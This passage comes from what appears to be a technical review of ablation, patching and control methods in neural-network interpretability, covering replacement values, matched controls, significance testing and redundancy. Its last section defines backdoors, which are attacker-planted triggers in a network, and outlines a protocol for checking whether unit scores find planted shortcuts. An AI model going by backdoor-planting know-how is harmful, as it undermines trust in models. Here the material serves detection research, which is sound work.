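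Using the peak did the least damage in the two language models, but the advantage is clear only in Mistral. In the vision transformer, the three methods were about equal. This is unsurprising because most of these neurons have distributions centred on zero, so the peak, the mean and zero nearly coincide. Resampling did much worse, leaving 18–30% in the language models, but Pochinkov and colleagues took the values from random characters, random tokens or generated text. Values from ordinary text might have done less damage.

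The peak depends on the reference images and can be a poor replacement value for a unit with two common values. If a filter is either off or strongly on, and most of the reference images show its preferred class, the peak will be at the "on" value, and the ablation will leave the filter's signal in place for that class.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson replace a unit's activation with the constant that changes the network's output least:

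a* = the value of *a* that minimises the average over *x* in *D* of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the original output, M(x, a) is the output with the unit held at *a*, and L measures the difference between them. For L, the paper uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two outputs assign the same probabilities.

Let g(a) be the average loss with the unit held at *a*, and let g(a*) be its minimum. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than g(a*). Zero and mean ablation hold the unit at a single value, so their losses, g(0) and g(mean), are at least g(a*). Resampling draws *a* at random, so its loss is an average of g over the draws, which also can't be lower than the minimum. Because all these methods remove the same information, Li and Janson attribute any loss above g(a*) to spoofing.

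By this measure, much of the damage in ordinary ablations is spoofing. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time as the model completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. The figures may be less extreme for single neurons, because optimal ablation can adjust many constants for an attention head but only one for a neuron.

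There is no exact formula for the optimal constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does this for up to 1,000 steps per component and stops early if the loss on separate data no longer improves. For thousands of units, an approximation is cheaper. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives one from a second-order expansion of the loss:

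c* = (Σ hₛaₛ − Σ gₛ) / Σ hₛ

The sums run over the inputs *s*. On each input, aₛ is the unit's activation, and gₛ and hₛ are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to that activation. The first part of the formula is a mean that gives more weight to inputs where the loss curves sharply. With Li and Janson's loss, the slopes are all zero, because the intact network matches its own output and any change can only increase the difference. If the curvature is also the same for every input, the optimal constant is the ordinary mean.

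Optimal ablation therefore needs a suitable reference set, just as mean ablation does. If *D* contains only waterfall images and L is the squared change in the margin, the best constant for filter B is 3.0 and the average margin stays at 2.5. The loss must also compare the ablated output with the original. If researchers instead chose the constant that gave the highest margin, they would set B as high as possible, because the margin rises without limit as B increases.

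Li and Janson acknowledge that some units may have no neutral value, because every value they take conveys strong information, and that a tuned constant might activate mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task. A low loss under optimal ablation shows that the network can do without the unit's information when the right constant replaces its output, but not that it would still perform well if the unit output zero.

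### How often the choice matters

In several studies, the replacement value changed the size of the damage but not the overall pattern. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) took the 0.1% of neurons that seemed most important for one task and replaced their activations with those from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on related tasks and 2.5 points on unrelated ones. Using means or zeros instead gave similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads that mattered for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Performance dropped by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means.

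The choice of replacement value matters more when researchers keep a few components and replace all the others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested this in a language model, which kept its original prediction in 33% of cases when the other components were replaced with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Zeros looked best partly because they also removed components that had been lowering the predicted word's score. When the same study replaced only the chosen components and kept the rest, the results for the three methods were within seven points of each other.

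The choice of replacement can also affect how components rank. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes replacement activations from the same sentence with different names. The correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

### Twelve neurons with a nearly constant signal

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found neurons in a language model that behave much like filter B. In the first of his two studies, he gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, ten questions about capital cities. The model had to answer each question with the letter of one of two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. He measured the margin between the correct letter and the other one.

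For each question, Yavuz estimated the effect of zeroing every neuron in two layers, using gradient times activation, and then zeroed each neuron in turn to measure the real effect. He selected the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. He made all changes at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. He then replaced the activations of the 12 neurons in several ways:

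| Intervention | Median change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | −27% |
| Set 12 random neurons from the same layers to zero | 0% |
| Use values from another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Use values from another question with the other correct letter | +1% |
| Use the mean over other questions | 0% |

The neurons easily passed the random control and other common checks. Yavuz zeroed all 4,096 combinations of the 12, and the effect of each combination was almost exactly the sum of the single effects. The combinations ranked nearly the same when he rephrased the questions. One neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after he swapped the two options. On ten new questions, zeroing the original neurons still cut the margin by 24%, while zeroing random neurons changed it by about 1%.

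Yet the neurons appear to carry no information specific to any question. Their activations had a median size of 2.53 and typically differed by only 0.12 from their mean on the other questions. Setting them to zero moved them about 21 times as far as they normally vary. The model relies on this nearly constant signal, but the signal does not help it distinguish Paris from Stockholm. The selection method favoured such neurons because both gradient times activation and zero ablation give high scores to a neuron that is strongly active on every input.

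All the replacement values came from questions about capitals in the same format, so the neurons could still carry information that these prompts share, such as that the next token should be an option letter. Values from unrelated text would test this. Yavuz also used only one random set per question, although the effect was close to zero each time. Neither limitation changes his main point that a random control shows the chosen neurons matter more than others, but testing whether their information about the current input matters requires values from other inputs.

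### Why a mean can do more damage than zero

Morcos and colleagues found the opposite pattern in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. As they ablated more feature maps, accuracy fell significantly more when they fixed each map at its mean over the training images than when they fixed it at zero. They used zero in all their other experiments, as pruning studies generally do.

Morcos and colleagues do not explain the difference, but sparse activations could. Suppose a filter is at 0 on 95% of images and at 10 on the rest, so its mean is 0.5. Setting it to zero changes nothing on 95% of images, while setting it to 0.5 adds a weak signal on those images and still removes almost all of the signal on the rest. With a hundred such filters held at their means, the next layer receives a hundred weak signals on every image instead of the usual five or so strong ones. They also computed the mean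 separately for each position, so each ablated map became a blurred average that no real image would produce.

The two results are compatible because Yavuz's neurons never had activations close to zero, whereas ReLU filters often do. A histogram of a unit's activations shows which case applies, and reporting the damage under both zero and mean ablation shows how much the result depends on the choice. Researchers sometimes also prefer zero for practical reasons. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which studies models that score a chatbot's answers, used zero because mean ablation gave more variable results.

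Networks trained with dropout, which randomly sets units to zero, can also learn to treat zero as neutral. But Li and Janson warn that dropout encourages a network to spread the same computation over many units. Retraining with dropout would therefore make zero ablation more accurate, but the results would apply to a different network from the one being tested.

### Sham changes

A common sham change records a unit's activation and writes the same value back. The output should not change, and if it does, the code is altering something else. *RouteVerify* (2026) uses this check and notes that passing it only validates the implementation and does not show whether the unit matters.

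Another sham is to install the intervention code but leave the intervention off. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) did this with an image generator and got 100 images identical to the originals in every pixel. The study also measured how much its outcome, the FID (a distance between two sets of images), varied without any intervention. Changing only the random seed produced an FID of about 115, while the real interventions produced FIDs of 432 to 996.

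Sham changes do not always leave the output exactly the same, because computers can round numbers differently when inputs are batched differently. In his second study, Yavuz used 16-bit numbers to save memory and repeated some measurements with a different batch size. The results differed by up to 0.5 logits in the worst of three models, so he could not have relied on a smaller effect in that model. For the study of capitals, he used 32-bit numbers after finding that 16-bit logits were too coarse to measure the effects of single neurons. He also included an unmodified prompt in every batch and measured each effect against it.

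### Matched controls

Ablating random units that match the flagged ones in number and location shows how much damage to expect regardless of which units are removed. Estimating this takes more than one random draw. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* ablated five random attention heads, performance on GSM8K fell by 6.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8%. With a single draw, the measured drop could easily have been zero or twice the average.

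Zhao and colleagues compared each of the 24 sets of neurons they tested with 20 random sets. Only seven had significantly larger effects than the random sets. In one model, ablating the neurons most associated with healthy speakers changed 88% of the correct "healthy" answers to "impaired". Ablating the random sets changed 16%, so some of the 88% probably reflects general disruption.

Random units may also be too weak a comparison, because many are inactive on most inputs and zeroing them changes little. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared their eight strongest sets with random sets of similar activity, and six of the eight still had larger effects. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched its controls by activation size and found that the tested features did more damage than the controls, even among the least active quarter.

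A control for mean ablation should move activations as far as the ablation does. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the activations of neurons that seemed specific to one language with their means on other languages. It then shifted the activations of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This did only about 1% as much damage, so the size of the change could not explain the effect.

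Kousar and Zia's control takes the change that mean ablation makes to a block's output and shuffles it among the block's channels, which keeps the change's size and location but scrambles its content. In their smallest MambaVision model, ablating the most damaging block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, and the shuffled changes lowered it by 1.29. Any change of that size at that point would have done similar damage, so the drop from ablation doesn't show that this block was the most important in the network. The control can detect real differences. In DeiT-Small, another image classifier, some ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled changes did.

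They also found that relying on one shuffle can mislead. For the first block of a third classifier, the real ablation appeared 1.65 points worse than a single shuffled change, but only 0.32 points worse than the average of ten. A single neuron has only one value, so it can't be shuffled, but changing another neuron by the same amount serves the same purpose.

All these controls take the flagged set as given. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) also tests the selection procedure by shuffling the class labels, repeating the whole selection and ablating the resulting units. If ablating these units does as much damage as ablating the original ones, the procedure is finding generally influential units rather than units specific to the class.

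### Accuracy, margin and loss

Overall accuracy can hide a large loss on one class, as with the waterfall unit, and accuracy on a single class is measured on fewer images. Neither detects damage that leaves the network's answers unchanged. In Yavuz's study of capitals, for example, removing the neurons did not cut the margin by even half for any combination of the 12.

The margin reflects these smaller changes, but it compares the correct class with only one rival. If an ablation makes a third class overtake the correct one, the network gets the answer wrong, but the margin over the original rival may stay the same. Choosing the rival before the ablation and reporting accuracy alongside the margin guards against missing such errors.

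The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged over inputs, so it accounts for all the competing answers at once. A few inputs can dominate this average. If an ablation lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.0001 on one image in 100, the network gets that image wrong and the average loss rises by about 0.09. Lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.82 on all 100 images raises the loss by about the same amount but probably changes no answers.

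The loss also depends on the network's confidence. The smallest MambaVision model is underconfident, with an average confidence of 61% and an accuracy of 82%. When Kousar and Zia disabled part of its mechanism for processing image sequences, it became more confident and made more mistakes, but its average loss fell. For this reason, they also recorded the rank of the correct class among all 1,000 classes, which does not change if the network merely becomes more or less confident.

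Li and Janson measure loss against the network's original output instead of the correct answers. Ablation can never improve this loss, so a unit that consistently causes mistakes still counts as one the network relies on. If the loss were based on correct answers, removing such a unit would lower it. The original output is the better standard for explaining what a network does, while the correct answers are better for deciding whether it performs well without the unit.

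### How much damage could be chance

Because the same images go through the network twice, only the images whose outcome changes provide evidence about accuracy. Suppose that ablating a unit causes the network to get 14 images wrong that it had classified correctly, and 4 right that it had misclassified. If the ablation had no systematic effect, each of the 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, as in 18 tosses of a coin. The exact two-sided p-value, from a version of McNemar's test, is twice the probability of four or fewer heads:

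p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2¹⁸ = 0.031

This p-value is below 0.05, but if the researcher tested 20 flagged units, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0025. A result of 16 images lost and 2 gained would meet that threshold, with p = 0.0013. A result of 10 lost and none gained would also meet it, with p = 0.002, although the net loss of ten images is the same as in the original result. Readers can't run this test if a report gives only the net drop in accuracy.

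Searching for the worst-affected class can also make random changes look like damage. Suppose each class has 200 test images and an ablation flips 4% of the outcomes at random, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. On average, eight outcomes per class change, and the net change has a standard deviation of √8, or 2.8 images, which is 1.4 percentage points. The worst of 365 classes will typically be about 2.9 standard deviations below average, so chance alone lowers its accuracy by about 4 points. If the researcher also searches through 256 filters, the worst combination of filter and class drops by about 6 points.

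The 50-point loss on waterfall images is far beyond this range, but a 5-point loss on a filter's worst class would mean little. The simplest solution is to choose the class before the ablation, using the activation score that flagged the unit. Alternatively, the researcher can find the worst class with half of the images and measure its loss on the other half.

To conclude that the network can do without a unit, a researcher has to decide in advance how small a loss counts as negligible and show that the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that limit. Failing to find a significant loss is not enough. If the 14 lost and 4 gained images came from a class of 200, the 90% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 1.6 to 8.4 points. Kousar and Zia set their limit at 0.1 points and needed all 50,000 test images, averaged over 12 blocks, to get an interval narrow enough to meet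 it.

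## Redundant units, groups of units and swapped activations

An ablation that leaves the answer unchanged is weak evidence that a network does not use the unit. In the waterfall example, zeroing filter C lowers the average margin from 2.5 to 0.5, and so does zeroing filter D. The answer is still "waterfall" each time, so a researcher who tested the filters separately and recorded only the answers would conclude that the network relies on neither. Zeroing both lowers the margin to −1.5, and the answer changes to the rival class.

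Here the margin gives some warning, because each ablation uses up 2.0 of the 2.5 points available. In other networks even the margin stays where it was. In the earlier example where the output is min(*y*₁ + *y*₂, 1) and both activations are 1, zeroing either unit changes nothing, but zeroing both lowers the output to 0. The interaction between two units separates these cases:

interaction = effect of ablating both − effect of ablating the first − effect of ablating the second

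For C and D the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, because their effects on the margin add up. For the saturated pair it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so either unit can stand in for the other. The interaction is negative when the output needs both units at once. If the output is *y*₁ × *y*₂, removing either unit lowers it as much as removing both, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

Testing every pair takes a lot of compute in large layers, since a layer of 512 filters has 130,816 pairs. Pairwise tests can also miss redundancy. If three units feed the saturated output, each with an activation of 1, removing any two changes nothing and every pairwise interaction is zero.

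Duplicate units exist in the network before any ablation. An ablation can also look harmless because later layers compensate for the removed units, or because opposing effects cancel.

### Later layers that make up for a loss

When a network compensates for an ablated component, later components contribute more than they did before. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found this compensation between layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect.

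Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how backup heads compensate for ablated ones in GPT-2 small, using Li and Janson's task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Three attention heads, known as name movers, do much of the copying of that name to the output. Ablating all three lowered the right name's margin over the other only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

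The backups' contribution could rise without helping to preserve the answer, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The model lost a further 0.57 of the margin, which shows that the change in the backups had partly compensated for the removal.

Scores computed from the intact network can miss a backup unit completely. Suppose the output is min(*p* + *b*, 1), where unit *p* has an activation of 2 and unit *b* an activation of 1. A third unit, *n*, also has an activation of 1 but no connection to the output. In the intact network, *b* has zero gradient and zero ablation effect because the output is saturated, so its activation, gradient and ablation effect all match those of *n*. Once *p* is removed, zeroing *b* lowers the output from 1 to 0, while zeroing *n* still has no effect. Scores that draw on other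 states of the network can distinguish the two units. The Shapley value is 0.5 for *b* and 0 for *n*, and conductance from an all-zero baseline is 0.33 for *b* and 0 for *n*.

Their own method measures each candidate's ablation effect twice, once with a chosen set of main units in place and once with that set removed:

growth = size of the effect with the main units removed − size of the effect with them in place

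This takes two runs per candidate on each input, plus two shared runs. In GPT-2 small, growth picked out the eight backups from 141 candidate heads with an AUC of 0.94, against 0.67 for the best score based on the intact model alone. Removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, lowered the AUC to 0.40, so the method finds backups for the particular heads removed. The evidence beyond this well-studied case is weaker. In 12 further tests, growth agreed with the measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

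Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups switch on at all. They argue that later units already respond to the main unit's signal in the intact model, some of them by pushing against it, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. They tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons by degrees and measured how much each later unit contributed to the margin:

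contribution = constant + γ × λ

The dose λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neuron is set midway between its values on a true statement and its false twin, and −1 when it is set to its value on the twin. Straight lines fitted to later units' contributions at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. If a unit switched on only after a loss, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the contribution rose as the signal weakened. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma 2 9B rose from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then inverted the signal.

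The dose scale also shows how drastic zero ablation can be. If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false twin, the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement then gives a dose of −4, which is four times as far past the midpoint as the twin's value.

The straight lines held only between −1 and 1, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units because these units promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold for units in general. They got a similar result in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test on the names task followed the line, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues' figures are compatible with this, because the eight backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, so they were never fully dormant.

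A dormant backup has no measurable effect until something else fails, whereas ablating a unit that opposes the main signal raises the margin even when that unit is ablated alone. In both cases, ablating only the main unit understates its contribution.

Some apparent repair may just be rescaling. Language models repeatedly divide their activations by the activations' overall size, so removing one component can enlarge the rest. When Gong and colleagues fixed these divisors at their original values, the backups still grew about 80% as much. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the changes they checked to rescaling.

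Image classifiers also compensate for ablation. Kousar and Zia ablated pairs and groups of blocks in MambaVision and compared the results with scrambled changes of the same size. The amount of compensation depended on what the blocks had computed, and the size of the change could not explain it.

### Single neurons below the noise floor

A large network can spread a behaviour over so many neurons that ablating any one of them has no measurable effect. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) reports this for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On GSM8K maths problems, the median effect of ablating a single neuron on the loss over the reasoning text was 0.000024. Sham changes no bigger than rounding errors shifted the loss by about 0.0001, so most of the single-neuron effects were smaller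 than the noise.

Mishra then measured groups of neurons on two separate halves of the problems and correlated the rankings:

| Neurons per group | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

He concludes that importance in this model cannot be localised to fewer than about 100 neurons. The table supports a weaker claim, that his measurements cannot rank smaller groups reliably. If every neuron had a small real effect, the effects added up, and the noise were equally large for groups of any size, then agreement of 0.06 for single neurons would imply about 0.65 for groups of 30 and about 0.86 for groups of 100. Agreement would rise with group size even if each neuron had its own stable importance. More problems or more precise arithmetic might make smaller groups measurable.

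Ablating a whole group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 45 of the 50 groups tested, even though the sum of the members' separate effects on the loss was negative in all 50. The group's effect was typically about a tenth the size of that sum.

Mishra attributes this to neurons cancelling one another. This does happen in networks. If one neuron adds 3 to the margin and another subtracts 3, ablating both changes nothing, although each matters on its own. But a signed sum of single effects already includes this cancellation, so cancellation alone cannot make the sum ten times as large as the group's effect, or negative every time. Strong interactions between the neurons could explain the pattern, but a small constant error in the measurements would also produce it. An error of −0.00001 per measurement adds −0.001 to the sum of 100 single effects but only −0.00001 to the group's effect. Subtracting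 the average effect of the sham changes from every measurement would show whether such an error is the cause.

The paper does not make entirely clear how he obtained the single-neuron figures. It describes them as ablations, but its limitations section lists attribution patching as the estimator for neurons. The attribution patching estimates had a rank correlation of 0.65 with real ablations and did not meet the standard he had set for them.

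Noisy scores for single neurons can still pick out an important group. Ablating the top 1% of neurons by score raised the loss by 0.70, while random groups raised it by 0.007 to 0.085. A researcher with such scores can justify claiming that the model relies on the flagged group, but not that the tenth-ranked neuron matters more than the fiftieth. Mishra tested neurons in only one model family and on one kind of task, so the figure of 100 may not apply elsewhere.

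Another of Mishra's experiments shows redundancy in the text itself. By the time a reasoning model reaches its final answer, it has usually written that answer already and can copy it. The loss on the answer was therefore close to zero in four models from the same family, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and scores based on it did little to identify the attention heads the reasoning needed. Mishra pruned the lowest-scoring 12–13% of heads in the two smaller models. Accuracy was 27.6 points lower in one and 32.2 points lower in the other when he scored heads by the answer instead of the reasoning. Results for the larger models varied too much between runs to show which scoring method was better.

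### Patching, necessity and sufficiency

Patching gives a unit the activation it takes on another input, called the donor. If a researcher runs the waterfall classifier on a kitchen photograph and patches filter C with its activation from a waterfall photograph, C rises from 0.2 to 2.0, which adds 1.8 to the waterfall margin. Zeroing C on the kitchen photograph would change that margin by only 0.2. A unit that has almost no effect on the output for an image can therefore still push the network towards another answer when its activation is changed.

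Researchers often use ablation to test whether units are necessary and patching to test whether they are sufficient. A group is necessary for an answer if the network stops giving that answer when they ablate the group. It is sufficient if patching only that group produces the answer. Both properties depend on the rest of the network. For example, filter C is unnecessary while filter D works but becomes necessary once D is removed. Some researchers reserve "sufficient" for a stricter test, in which they keep the chosen units and replace all the others, as Arora and colleagues did.

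Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, explains why the two tests can disagree. In his simplified model, each unit adds its activation times a fixed weight β to the margin, and changing one unit leaves the others as they were. Then:

change from patching = β × (activation on the donor − activation on the current input)

change from zeroing = −β × activation on the current input

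The effect of patching a unit depends on how much its activation differs between the two inputs, whereas the effect of zeroing it depends on how active it is on one of them. Either effect can be larger. For example, Filter B is almost as active on other images as on waterfalls, so zeroing it on a waterfall image does far more damage than patching it from another image.

Khemais also constructs the opposite case. Two or more units each have a weight of 1 and an activation of −0.5 on the current input and 1 on the donor. The current margin is −1. Patching any one unit adds 1.5, so the margin rises to 0.5 and the answer flips. Zeroing any one adds only 0.5, so the margin stays negative at −0.5. Each unit is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Nothing in the network has responded to the ablation, even though the result looks like self-repair.

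If the replacement value is a mean, the second formula becomes β × (mean − activation on the current input). The two tests then give similar results when the mean is close to the donor's value. Much of their disagreement therefore comes from the familiar problem of choosing a replacement value.

Khemais checked the theory on small transformers trained to look up symbols. Each input lists three pairs of symbols, then names one symbol whose partner the network must give. A marker indicates whether the query is in plain form or in a fixed code. In one network, patching the output of a single feed-forward layer between the two forms flipped the answer in 85% of 20 test pairs, so the layer was usually sufficient to change the answer. Removing the same signal from the layer's weights still left 57% of the answers correct, so the signal was often unnecessary.

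Another of these networks shows that a larger ablation is not always more harmful. Removing part of one attention head made the network treat 93% of plain queries as coded, though it still answered 96% of coded queries correctly. When Khemais also removed part of the feed-forward layer in the same block, the failure reversed. The network read 98% of coded queries literally and answered 99.7% of plain ones correctly. He calls such a failure a conditional collapse because the network applies one rule to both kinds of query.

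In the simplified model, any two ablations that cleanly remove the distinction between the forms must fail in the same direction. The reversal shows that at least one of these ablations did not cleanly remove it. The model also ignores the influence of real units on one another, and its predictions became less accurate as this influence grew (correlation −0.83 across 39 ablations).

Patching has the same difficulty with interactions. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching one component includes its interactions with the others. On the names task in GPT-2, when a component's importance depended on the state of other components, patching either missed the component or overstated its importance.

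### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Even when zeroing a group changes the answer, some of its members may be unnecessary. In the waterfall example, zeroing B, C and D together flips the answer, but so does zeroing only B, or only C and D. The sets {B} and {C, D} are minimal, because neither flips the answer with a member missing, and disjoint, because they share no filter. Each set flips the answer by itself, so neither is the only group the answer depends on.

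Yavuz searched for such subsets in his second study. He started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, where removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". He wrote 20 two-step questions of the same kind for three smaller models and kept those that each model could answer. To say who killed the main character's father, for instance, a model has to work out that the main character is Simba and then that the killer is Scar. He did not test the 18 neurons from Goodfire's demonstration.

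For each question, he ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character?") and copied activations from that run into the run on the full question. As in his study of capitals, he selected 12 neurons per question and measured all 4,096 subsets. He counted an answer as flipped when the model ranked the intermediate name above the correct answer.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
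|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest flipping subset, median and range | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped answers with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to flip the answer in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In many cases, two sets with no neurons in common could each flip it.

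Most of this redundancy seems to resemble that of C and D, whose effects add up until they cross a threshold. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted by more than Yavuz's cut-off, although he could not have detected small interactions. On average, a subset's effect was about a fifth smaller than the sum of its members' individual effects. The selection method probably contributed to this result, because it favoured neurons that matter individually and could miss those that matter only in combination.

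If effects add up and all point the same way, two disjoint subsets can each flip an answer only when the whole group's effect is more than twice the margin. Such alternative subsets should therefore be common when the margin is small and rare when it is large. Yavuz found them for 13 of 15 answers with a margin below 4 and for 4 of 13 with a larger margin. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, but the arithmetic is a reason to expect the pattern. A claim that a group is unique is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the original margin.

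The neurons' effect was largely specific to the original question. When Yavuz rephrased it, the subsets kept almost the same ranking (correlations of 0.97 to 0.98). The same 12 neurons removed 152–189% of the margin on the original question, but only 9–18% on other two-step questions, with activations copied from those questions' own first steps. In his study of capitals, by contrast, a nearly constant signal affected every question.

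Even so, the neurons do more than carry the intermediate name. Patching them with activations from a different two-step question, unrelated to Simba, still removed 85–92% of the margin, so much of the flip comes from disrupting the correct answer. Patching them with activations from the matching first step also had a more specific effect. It raised the logit of the intermediate name by a median of 4.1, compared with 2.7 for zeroing a set of neurons chosen for that purpose.

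"Smallest" here means smallest among subsets of the 12 chosen neurons. The models have many thousands of other neurons, some of which might form a smaller set. Exhaustive testing also quickly becomes impractical, because 20 neurons have more than a million subsets and 30 have more than a billion.

### Turning filters up

Amplification multiplies a unit's activation instead of replacing it. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* applies this test to a 224-filter classifier trained on CIFAR-10. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of original and target classes, the researchers picked eight filters associated with the target and multiplied their activations by 30, 50 and 70 in separate trials. A trial succeeded if the prediction switched to the target and the target's probability rose by more than 0.1. Amplifying the chosen filters succeeded in 76.3% of the 270 trials,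 compared with 6.7% for eight random filters.

Much of the success depended on how the researchers chose the filters. One filter scored 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats, so amplifying it to obtain "cat" would favour "dog" even more. They therefore used only filters whose highest-scoring class was the target. Without this rule, the success rate was 58.9%.

The experiment shows that these filters can push the classifier towards the right class. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier relies on them, because ordinary images do not make a filter 70 times as active as usual. In a linear network, a filter that normally adds 0.05 to a margin adds 3.5 when amplified 70 times, enough to overturn a margin of 2.5 on its own. Amplification also cannot test a filter whose activation is zero on the original image, because multiplying zero leaves it unchanged.

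The success rate rose from 44% when the researchers multiplied activations by 10 to about 80% when they multiplied them by 70 or more. The paper gives no success rate for 1.5, the system's default for interactive use. A result at 1.5 or 2 would be more relevant to the network's normal operation.

The random control supports the choice of filters, but it counts a trial as a success only when the prediction changes to one particular class out of the nine wrong ones. If amplifying random filters always changed the prediction to a wrong class picked at random, the success rate would be about 11%, so the 6.7% figure is compatible with random filters disrupting the classifier very often. Reporting how often the prediction changed to any wrong class would show whether they did.

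The paper also reports a success rate of 97.8%, but this is not a test of the original method, because the researchers reached it by returning to 25 class pairs that had failed and trying other images, repeated amplification and multipliers up to 1,000. They say these 25 pairs failed at every initial strength, which would limit success at any one strength to 72%. This conflicts with the figure of about 80%, so the exact rates are uncertain.

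Their ablation test is better evidence of reliance. They took 100 correctly classified images from each class and zeroed the eight filters most associated with that class. Accuracy fell by 38.3 points, compared with 3.6 points for random filters. The difference between chosen and random filters grew from 11.2 points with three filters to 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight, as expected if several filters contribute to recognizing a class. For deer, the difference was only 4.7 points. The scores for deer were spread more evenly across filters, so the classifier may have been able to use the remaining ones. Zeroing more of the deer filters together would test that.

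## Testing scores on networks with a known shortcut or backdoor

In most networks, nobody knows in advance which units a score should flag. Researchers can solve this by training a network to rely on a cue they have chosen, such as a watermark, a background or a small patch of pixels, and then checking whether the score flags the units that carry the cue. A cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general is called a shortcut. A backdoor is a shortcut planted by an attacker. The network behaves normally unless an input contains the planted cue, called the trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose.

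### Building the test

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, planted a shortcut by blending a handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph. In the skewed training set, the digit matched the photograph's class in 127 of every 128 images. In the clean set, they picked the digit at random, so it did not help predict the class. On test images with random digits, a ResNet-18 trained on the clean set misclassified 4.3%, and one trained on the skewed set misclassified 25.3%. The 21-point gap measures the harm done by the shortcut.

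They used this design to study layers. A test of unit scores could follow the same plan:

1. Prepare two training sets from the same images, one in which the cue predicts the class and one in which it does not.
2. Train a network on each, with the same starting weights, settings and order of images. The network trained on the second set is the clean twin.
3. Confirm the reliance with an input-level counterfactual, which means showing each network the same test image with and without the cue. The first network's answers should change often and the twin's rarely.
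4. Score the units and fix the flagged set before looking for the units that carry the cue.
5. Find the carriers by patching. On an image with the cue, give a unit the activation it has on the cue-free version. The unit is a carrier if this undoes part of the cue's effect on the margin.
6. Compare the flagged units with the carriers.

The outcomes are recall, precision and the false-alarm rate, calculated over units instead of images. Recall is the share of carriers that the score flags, precision is the share of flagged units that are carriers, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-carriers that the score flags.

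Running the score on the clean twin provides another check. The digits appeared just as often in the twin's training data, so some of its units may respond to them, but its answers do not depend on them. A score that flags equally many "digit units" in both networks is not measuring reliance on the digit.

Step 5 is the hardest. The input test shows that the network relies on the cue but not which units carry it, and patching one unit at a time can miss units that carry the cue redundantly.

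### Six filters and a digit

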